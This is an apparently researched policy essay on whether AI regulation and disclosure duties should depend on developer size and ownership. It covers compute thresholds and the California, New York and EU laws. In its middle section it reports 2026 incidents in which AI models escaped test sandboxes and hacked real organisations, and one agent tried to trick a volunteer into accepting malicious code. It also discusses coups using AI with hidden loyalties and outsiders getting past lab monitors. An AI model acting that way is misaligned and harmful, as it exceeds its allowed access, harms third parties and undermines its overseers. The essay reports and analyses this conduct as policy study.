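# Should AI regulation and openness requirements vary with developer size and ownership?

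## Where the question comes from and the terms it needs

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models; many more organisations only use or adapt them. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and do much of this work out of public view. People who object to that usually want governments to regulate these companies, or want the companies to be more open, or both. Legislators and scholars disagree about whether a start-up, a non-profit, a state laboratory or a company with a well-regarded founder should have the same duties as the largest firms.

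### The exchange of February 2020

Elon Musk called for both AI regulation and openness on the evening of 17 February 2020. That day, MIT Technology Review had published Karen Hao's *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020), a profile of the AI lab Musk had helped found. Hao had spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews. According to Slashdot's summary, she found that competition and the need for money had weakened the lab's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration, and that it had become obsessed with secrecy and its own image.

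OpenAI put those ideals in writing in its founding statement of December 2015, where it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. On an early mission page, it said it would not keep information private for private benefit, but expected in the long term to keep some technologies private for safety. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In 2019, the lab at first withheld a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of disinformation, set up an arm that could pay investors a capped profit, and took $1 billion from Microsoft, as Brown recounted in *OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk says secretive A.I. firm 'should be more open'*. By 2020, outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI was withholding something for safety or for advantage.

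Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, answered on Twitter that OpenAI "should be more open" and that "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla." When asked whether national governments or global bodies should do the regulating, he replied "Both", according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns that all A.I. must be regulated, even at Tesla* (2020). He also said it was reasonable to worry about the lab's drift from non-profit to business. He wrote that he did not have high confidence "for safety" in Dario Amodei, who was then OpenAI's research director and later co-founded Anthropic.

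Musk's complaints were about OpenAI's secrecy, its finances and one of its leaders, but his remedy covered every organisation working on advanced AI, including his own car company. Getting from those complaints to that remedy requires a further premise, which he left unstated. Someone could share all of his complaints and conclude only that OpenAI should publish more or change its management.

In July 2017, Musk told US state governors that regulators should make companies pause and check that their systems are safe, as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. He argued that regulators would have to do this for "all the teams in the game", because otherwise each firm's shareholders would ask why it was moving more slowly than its competitor. Since this argument rests on competition rather than anyone's bad character, it also applies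 to Musk's own firm.

Musk's 2020 argument has limits. It arguably doesn't apply to a developer too far behind to put any pressure on the leaders. It also refers to shareholders, which a non-profit doesn't have, although Hao's account of a lab that began as a non-profit and still came under mounting pressure for funding suggests that this offers little protection. And its conclusion is a compulsory pause for safety checks, which need not involve telling the public anything. The argument is still worth examining even though Musk has since changed his position. By July 2026 he wanted rival labs to review one another's models, with government as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

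### How rules can differ between developers

"All orgs" is one possible answer to whom a rule should cover. Most regulation in other fields covers fewer organizations by setting a threshold, a number above which a legal duty applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives examples. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and workplace-safety rules partly exempt those with ten employees or fewer.

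Size is the most familiar basis for such a line, but a legislator might measure it by revenue, research spending, or staff, and these can give different results. Bommasani and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry that is only exploring AI would count as large. A rule for "large developers" therefore covers different companies depending on whether it counts all of a firm's business or only its AI work.

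A rule can instead depend on the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish model-based rules from developer-based ones, and both from rules on how people use AI. A model-based trigger depends on a property of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it or its score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A developer-based trigger, which they call entity-based, depends on a property of the organisation, such as its annual spending on AI research. The choice affects both which companies are covered and what the regulator can examine. A purely model-based rule may cover one of a company's models but not a smaller one. Under a developer-based rule, the regulator can look at the company's conduct as a whole, including practices that are not specific to any one model, such as how it guards its algorithmic secrets or watches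 for sabotage by insiders. Several US laws combine the two designs.

The timing of the measurement also matters. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but it can test the model's capabilities only once the model exists, and it learns how many people depend on the model only after release. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a law can hardly require careful handling of training data from a developer that learns it is covered only after deployment. They add that outsiders need some way to check the measurement, citing New York, where companies mostly did nothing under an AI law that let them decide for themselves whether it applied to them.

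Requirements could also vary with ownership. Developers may be private companies, listed companies, non-profits or state bodies, and some are foreign to any given country. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers vary in corporate status and location, but their example thresholds use headcount, cost, test results and numbers of users. One difficulty is that ownership changes. In under four years, OpenAI went from a pure non-profit to a capped-profit structure with $1 billion from Microsoft, and Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX.

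Finally, a rule could vary with the record or commitments of a developer's leaders. Few people propose writing this into law, but people commonly think this way when they accept secrecy from a lab whose founders they trust and object to it elsewhere. Musk's remark about Amodei was a judgement of this kind. When he said "including Tesla", he took the opposite position by refusing to exempt his own company, though he presumably trusted his own leadership most.

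### What "openness" can mean

OpenAI's name and its 2015 promises referred mainly to sharing research. Present-day demands for openness cover a wider range of practices, which differ in what the developer discloses and to whom:

- A published safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Anyone can read it, though often with passages removed.
- An incident report tells an authority that something has gone wrong, sometimes within a deadline of a few days.
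- A confidential report to a regulator carries information that the public never sees, such as trade secrets. Aviation has a well-known relative of this in the US system under which NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator.
- In an outside audit, independent examiners test the model or check the developer's claims about it.
- Open research means publishing papers, methods and code.
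- Open weights means releasing the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, so that others can run the model and change it.

Legislators have so far agreed most readily on published safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that all nine of the bills, codes and voluntary schemes it examines include one. Legislators have not agreed on audits, which Illinois requires but California and New York leave optional.

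The last item on the list causes the most confusion. Bommasani and colleagues write that "openness and transparency are not the same". A developer can release its weights without disclosing anything about its training data or safety tests, or publish a detailed account of both while keeping its weights private. Still, in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclose, those that released weights were more transparent on average, especially about how they built their models. Transparency was low overall, with average scores of 32% for the sources of training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for effects on the world after release.

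Regulation is a separate demand from any of these kinds of openness, and a person can consistently support one without the other. For example, the safety pause that Musk described to the governors could take place entirely in private, and OpenAI promised to publish without any law requiring it. Regulation and openness overlap in transparency duties, which are legal requirements to disclose something to the public, a regulator or an auditor.

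They can also conflict. Nearly all the schemes in the CSIS comparison require security measures, such as protecting model weights from unauthorised access, which is an odd duty to impose on a developer that gives its weights away. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes Musk as saying in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group held all the power. This argument for openness supports sharing research and weights. It gives hardly any support to confidential reports, which let officials monitor those who hold power but do not spread that power more widely.

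### Training compute

The most common model-based trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Some policy papers, including those by CSIS and by Ball and Ramakrishnan, describe FLOPs as operations per second, but that is a measure of hardware speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish limits on training from limits on possessing computing infrastructure, which can be used to run models as well as to train them.

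Researchers usually estimate the total with a formula from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's error. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) puts the backward pass at about twice as many operations as the first pass, or four per parameter, which brings the total to six.

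Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations (6 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) records that a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Several US laws now use the same figure. The model falls 4% short of it, and another 1.7 trillion training tokens would put it over. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days would require about 11,600 processors, each sustaining a million billion operations a second. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and this model far exceeds it.

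The formula is an approximation, and for a model this close to the threshold, what it omits can determine which side the model falls on. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and the usual practice is to count only the parameters active for each token. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active, the estimate would drop to 9.6 × 10^24, below even the European threshold. The formula also omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text, and this part grows with the length of the text.

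Counts can also omit stages of training. After learning from a large body of text, a model now typically goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and training reinforces the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this stage separately, at roughly ten operations per parameter per token instead of six, because the model must generate each answer and a reference copy must score it before the usual training step. Published figures often leave out reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, excludes it from its own total and notes that the stages counted differ among the models it compares. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers estimate everything after the initial training at 10 to 20% of the total. If the 9.6 × 10^25 operations in the example were only 90% of the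 total, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^26, which would put the model over the US threshold.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly increase the count of training operations. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds two operations per teacher parameter per token when the stronger "teacher" model scores all of the training text. Suppose a small developer trains a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with a 400-billion-parameter model as teacher. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^22 operations. The teacher's scoring takes 8 × 10^23, about thirteen times as many, and neither figure includes the 9.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher.

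Whoever drafts the law has to decide whether any of this should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions: whether to include the computation that generates artificial training data, whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They think such questions have too many possible answers, so two states with the same 10^26 threshold in their statutes could disagree about whether a model is covered. Bommasani and colleagues would keep training compute, if legislators use it at all, as a simple first filter for finding the developers that deserve a closer look.

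## What the case against secret development implies for other developers

Musk's complaints about one secretive lab do not by themselves justify his call for rules covering "all orgs." Several writers have since explained why they object to secret AI development, mostly with large companies in mind. Whether their reasons support rules for every developer depends on whether those reasons also apply to a small start-up, a non-profit, a government laboratory, or a group that releases its model weights.

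Three works from 2025 make most of the case against secret development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to hide it for months because it fears a public backlash, competitors, and a government that might shut the project down. He guesses that the public already hears of new capabilities three to nine months after they first exist. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the testing organisation Apollo Research, is about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers how a small group could use AI to take over a country.

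Older papers and some newer work give five reasons against secret development: outsiders cannot see a danger, power gathers in few hands, nobody outside can correct the developer's mistakes, the people affected have not consented, and leaders' promises are unreliable.

### Danger that outsiders cannot see

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from users' reports, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model in internal use produces none of this information. Regulators cannot find out for themselves which systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

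This matters because models can do harm before release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed that many companies' safety policies came close to assuming otherwise, since they centred on testing a model before the public got it. Such testing suits cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but a model that can break into computers is a risk to other people while its developer is still testing it.

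That risk became real in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible.

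Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own models until 20 July and told the public the next day. An OpenAI team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant this was. So the danger was hard to recognise even in other parts of the same company.

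OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the intrusions. Meta reported a similar incident in August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors that left the models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's models got out of their test environment on their own. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), an outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at all four developers.

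The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests other organisations' models, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The behaviour began three days before the institute discovered it. The institute then contained the incident within about an hour and has found no resulting real-world harm.

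Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warns against conflating the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents, since their causes differed, and notes that none of them happened in ordinary commercial use. The incidents are good evidence that harm can occur before a model is released, at least when someone has weakened the usual safeguards. But every model named in them came from one of four very large companies, so they provide no evidence about small developers' models.

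Still, the reason applies to a developer of any size that has a dangerous system outsiders cannot examine. A small start-up may be harder to see into than OpenAI, because it has fewer customers and ex-employees and fewer reporters covering it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that seems likely to keep all of its intermediate systems internal. A non-profit is no more visible, and it doesn't owe investors the filings that a listed company does. A government laboratory can classify its work. An open-weights group is as opaque as the others until it releases a model. After that, anyone can examine the model, but the group cannot take it back if someone finds a danger.

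Irregular's part in the incidents also shows that a firm that trains no frontier models can run another company's with the safeguards off. A rule for developers would cover that firm only indirectly, by making the developer responsible for its contractors. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without these safeguards.

Taken strictly, the case against secret development also applies to a harmless start-up, because outsiders who cannot see in cannot tell that it is harmless. That would justify inspecting everyone who trains a model, even a student with one graphics card, which is surely too much. Whether a developer owes outsiders an explanation therefore has to depend on something they can check. A training compute threshold is the usual candidate, and whether it is good enough depends on what small developers can build below it.

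### Power in few hands

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. A company head could give AI systems hidden loyalties, and the systems might pass every security test and act on those loyalties only once the military was using them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that far surpasses anyone else's abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. Secrecy makes the last two easier, since people who know about a capability can prepare for it. Forethought says all of this would require AI far more capable than that of 2025.

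A start-up whose models lag behind everyone else's has no such power, so this reason doesn't apply to it. Forethought expects that if many actors had similar capabilities, they could keep each other in check. But a small staff is no reassurance, and a 20-person start-up with a long lead would be close to the worst case. Once AI systems do most of the research, a leading project may need only a handful of people, which would leave few employees who could object or report what they see.

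Non-profit status changes little by itself. A strong, independent board that can overrule the leader would help, and a for-profit company can have one too.

Forethought names heads of state and military officials, along with company executives, as the people most likely to stage such a coup. It is particularly worried about a single national AI project, which could have a large lead. Nobody outside the project would have the expertise to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. Forethought accepts that centralising the work could also reduce racing between companies and better protect models from theft. Even so, an objection to secret corporate development based on the power it creates also applies to a secret state laboratory doing the same work.

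Open weights partly answer this objection, because nobody has exclusive access to a model that everyone can download. However, few organisations have the computing power to run millions of copies. The model could also still have hidden loyalties after its release. Forethought wants auditors to have the training data, and ideally the training code and its history, so that they can find such loyalties. It also doesn't want all capabilities made public, since some, such as military research, are dangerous in themselves.

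How much this reason should count depends partly on whether a project could pull far ahead unnoticed. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a forum post about AI that rapidly improves itself in secret, thinks this is unlikely and expects steadier acceleration with plenty of competition. Forethought thinks a sole leading project would be much more dangerous, but it sees a serious risk even with several comparable companies, because their executives, or senior officials, could still exploit their positions. Nobody has evidence that settles this, because the systems don't exist yet.

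### Mistakes and consent

In the secret project that Kokotajlo describes, a few dozen people would work out whether the newest AI systems are trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to act on. He compares them with the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects arguments with equally high stakes inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". He thinks opening up the project would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. That range is a guess, but there is firmer evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss.

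*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened.

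The 2026 incidents provide another example. Anthropic (2026) found a fourth break-in, from January, while gathering records to share with METR for an independent investigation. It also withdrew part of its July explanation that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real.

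A start-up has fewer people to catch its errors, so it arguably needs outside help more, but it may not get much because expert attention is scarce and goes mostly to the strongest models. Kokotajlo suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model a company still uses internally, which a firm of 20 people might struggle to supervise. Neither a non-profit's good intentions nor public ownership protects a developer from error. The UK institute's staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The institute did publish its mistakes and plans an outside review by METR. A classified laboratory would find this harder, and Kokotajlo expects the White House to admit few outside experts to a secret project for fear of leaks.

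The case against secret development applies least to open-weights groups, because researchers can study their models without asking permission. However, researchers cannot repair the copies that other people have already downloaded, or correct decisions that the group made before release.

The consent objection is that the people who would bear the risks of AI and live with its results have had no say. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then, in effect, decide almost everything, and someone would have to choose their values.

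People impose small risks on each other all the time without asking, for example by driving, so the objection applies to a start-up only if its system could seriously harm others. It applies equally to a non-profit, because having a mission to benefit humanity doesn't mean that humanity has consented to the risks. A democratic government has the best claim to an exemption, because citizens elected it and their legislature can oversee its laboratories. But voters cannot approve of something they know nothing about. The Manhattan Project's leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly, as Kokotajlo notes, because they feared that Congress would cut off the money. Foreigners may face the same risks, and they cannot vote in that government's elections.

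Publishing a model's weights doesn't secure public consent either, because people learn what the group has done when it is too late to object. Even when information comes early enough to help people object, it gives them no power to refuse. Kokotajlo concedes that under his proposals the same tiny group would still make the decisions, though a wider range of people would join the discussion. If the main complaint is that the public hasn't consented, disclosure is only a preparatory step, and the remedy has to include some public control over what developers do.

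### Promises

Kokotajlo used to think that the best protection against someone using AGI to seize power was for "good guys" to build it first. He now expects events to be chaotic enough that good people would also be tempted. Forethought argues that a company can easily adopt or drop an internal policy, whereas a law is harder to pass or repeal. OpenAI's retreat from its 2015 promises is one reason to take this seriously.

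The case against secret development applies to every kind of developer, because the people in charge or their plans can change. A start-up's founder may sell the company, a non-profit's board may change its mind, and a minister may lose office. A group that has always released its weights can stop when it has a model worth keeping to itself.

But unreliable promises do not create a duty on their own, because nobody needs a promise about a harmless model. Where one of the other reasons already applies, a developer's promise is not an adequate answer because it is unreliable. If nobody's assurances are good enough, Musk's cannot exempt Tesla, provided that Tesla has something dangerous.

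Kokotajlo still wants the heads of AI companies to promise publicly that they will not train AGI in secret, but he would add reporting requirements so that others could tell if they broke that promise.

The table gives the result for each reason and developer. The last column draws on proposals by Kokotajlo, Forethought and Charnock and colleagues.

| Reason | Small start-up | Non-profit | Government laboratory | Open-weights group | What to disclose, and to whom |
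|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen danger | Holds if it has a dangerous system | Holds on the same condition | Holds on the same condition; classification makes it worse | Holds until release | Capabilities and uses of internal models, to a regulator and auditors, with a public summary; incidents, also to those affected |
| Power in few hands | Holds only if its capabilities are far ahead | Holds on the same condition; a strong board helps | Holds strongly, above all for a single national project | Weaker, though few can run the model at scale | Who uses the best models, for what and with how much computing power, to staff, auditors, officials and legislators of all major parties |
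| Uncorrected mistakes | Holds; few staff to catch errors | Holds | Holds; secrecy keeps experts out | Weaker for the model, but holds for decisions before release | The argument that the system is safe and the test results behind it, to outside researchers and, where safe, the public |
| Missing consent | Holds if others face serious risk | Holds on the same condition | Weaker under open democratic control, except towards foreigners | Holds; people find out too late to refuse | Risks and planned decisions, to the public and its representatives, in advance |
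| Unreliable promises | Holds wherever another reason does | Holds wherever another reason does | Holds wherever another reason does | Holds wherever another reason does | Evidence that the developer keeps its commitments, to auditors with enough access to check |

### The case for some secrecy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for caution about openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals was plausibly good, but sharing code and science, and perhaps capabilities, could make the race between developers tighter. A developer with a comfortable lead can adopt a safety measure that delays it by some months and still stay ahead. If its rivals have all its results, the same delay may make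 it lose to a developer that skipped the measure.

Kokotajlo once held a similar view. He gave it up because he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, and the Chinese government would find out about secret development anyway. He observes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

The comparison is less convincing for rivals without a spy service. An American competitor or a small open-weights group might learn a good deal from an announcement that a capability is possible, and speed up as a result. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, partly agree. They write that if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to do the same.

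Theft is a stronger reason for secrecy. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in an interview that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model, and that security experts at the major labs assume China has probably already penetrated the labs. The risk of theft is a good reason to guard weights, but a poor reason to hide from the public that a model exists or what it can do, particularly if China already knows.

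Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A description of an unfixed security flaw helps attackers, and a detailed account of a monitoring system may help people or a misbehaving model evade it. When disclosing the 2026 incidents, the UK institute told GitHub, the software platform its agents had misused, before telling the public, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the victims.

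Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the public should know what the latest systems can do and be able to criticise the people making the decisions, and scientists should be able to study the models, but terrorists should not get the weights. Companies, non-profits and state laboratories could all accept these terms. An open-weights group would have to give up its defining practice of releasing weights, at least for dangerous models. Open-weights groups therefore have the most to lose from the case for secrecy, even though they do best on outside correction.

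Developers can disclose information confidentially when it is too sensitive to publish. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish general summaries and give the details to regulators and auditors through secure channels. The details might include how long internal models run without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Some facts, such as how an internal model is related to public ones, could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. This addresses most worries about trade secrets and theft, although each new recipient increases the risk of a leak.

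Confidential disclosure answers some objections to secrecy better than others. A competent regulator can learn of a danger in confidence and check whether a developer is keeping its word. It can also catch some mistakes, but with far fewer people than Kokotajlo hopes for. The public still has no chance to consent, because it is told nothing. Confidential disclosure could make the concentration of power worse if only the executive branch receives it. Kokotajlo imagines a president who has become party to a secret project and treats its whistleblower as a traitor. Forethought proposes informing several groups that can check one another, including legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and many of the project's own staff.

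### From openness to regulation

A developer could make all of these disclosures voluntarily, and doing so can do some good. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies' own reports, and OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic's search.

Voluntary disclosure is weak because the developer chooses what to reveal and when. When OpenAI published its technical report in August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, pointed to matters the company still had not disclosed. A company with many customers at least has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to be frank. A classified laboratory or a start-up with no product has much less reason to volunteer anything, so relying on goodwill may work worst for the developers that are hardest for outsiders to examine.

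Someone who argues for a legal duty to disclose must show not only that secrecy is bad but also that developers will not disclose enough unless the law makes them. Musk's argument from competition supports this for firms in the race, since each would fear giving something away while its rivals stayed silent. They must also show that the duty does enough good to justify its burden, and here size matters even if the reason for disclosure is the same for everyone. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report certain test scores at every major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They think this is unlikely to be too burdensome because frontier companies already run the tests when they release models. That reasoning does not apply to a small developer that does not run them, though it might owe the same explanation in a less burdensome form.

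After Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure. A containment rule would address the danger directly, whereas even full disclosure would have left the test environments connected to the internet. Regulators could reasonably require every organisation that tests dangerous models, including contractors and state bodies, to contain them, while requiring public reports from only a few.

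Kokotajlo's proposals have moved in this direction. In 2025 he asked for public statements by company heads, voluntary commitments and reporting rules. In 2026 his group published Plan A, which *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as essentially an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier development, so that each could take time over safety without fearing that the other was cutting corners. The deal would have to cover anyone able to break it, whether a company, a non-profit or a ministry. Whether it could safely ignore small laboratories depends on whether one of them might find a way to build frontier systems without enormous computing power.

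## Which developers present laws and bills cover

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on severe risks from frontier models. The European Union has rules for all general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most powerful. Congress is considering several bills and has passed none. Nearly all of these laws and bills do not cover small developers with modest models, but their criteria differ, so a developer can have full duties in Europe and none in California.

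### California's two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count as well as the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by leaving out reinforcement learning, as many published figures do. The Act does not mention failed runs or artificial training data.

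Every frontier developer has some duties, whatever its income. When it releases a new model, it must publish a short report, which need not cover the model's dangers. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The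 developer may not silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

Most of the requirements that would help outsiders judge how dangerous a model is apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other subjects, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another schedule they set in writing, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. They must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside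 the company.

The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. A start-up with a frontier model must report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. The start-up's employees can still sue over retaliation, and the Attorney General may be able to act under another statute.

Under these definitions, who owns or runs the developer matters only through the word "affiliate", which means a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The revenue test counts all of a group's business, not just its AI work. Money from investors is not ordinarily revenue, so a company can raise billions and stay in the lower tier. The Act does not define gross revenue, so it is less clear which tier a non-profit funded by large gifts would fall into.

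### How the revenue line moved

The revenue threshold came late. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, instead covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. That objection seems to favour a wider law, or at least one based on what a model can do, but the successor bill was narrower.

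When SB 53 came before an Assembly committee in July 2025, it applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for that hearing, proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". At that stage, all the bill's duties fell on "large developers", so a company below the revenue threshold would have had none, however powerful its model.

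By September, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the September hearing lists the increase among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also created the lower tier, so their effect on smaller companies was mixed. They reduced full duties to basic ones for a developer with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue, but imposed basic duties on one with $30 million, which previously had none.

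In the Act's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislature explains that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it does not claim that they are safe. It finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can change them. The bill's July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, though not to include poorer developers or those well behind the frontier. To include them, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal.

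### New York and Illinois

As the legislature passed it in 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required a frontier model to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Amendments in March 2026 dropped both the $100 million floor and the coverage of distilled models.

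At the processor speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take about 28 million processor-hours, which cost about $56 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A developer could therefore have exceeded the computing threshold and still fallen outside the original Act, which is no longer possible under the amended Act.

The amendment removed a rule that would probably have covered large distillation projects but not small ones. The small developer's distillation project in the earlier example takes about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, including the teacher's scoring. At the same price, that costs less than $500,000, a tenth of the old minimum.

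New York's law now has much the same structure as California's. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that both states use revenue only to define a large frontier developer, so neither sets a minimum revenue for frontier developers in general.

Illinois SB 315 is similar to these laws, except that it requires audits, according to the CSIS comparison. California's legislators also considered annual audits, which would have started in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow.

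### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also has tiers of duties, but none depends on revenue. Its duties for models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever they are based. The definition expressly includes public authorities.

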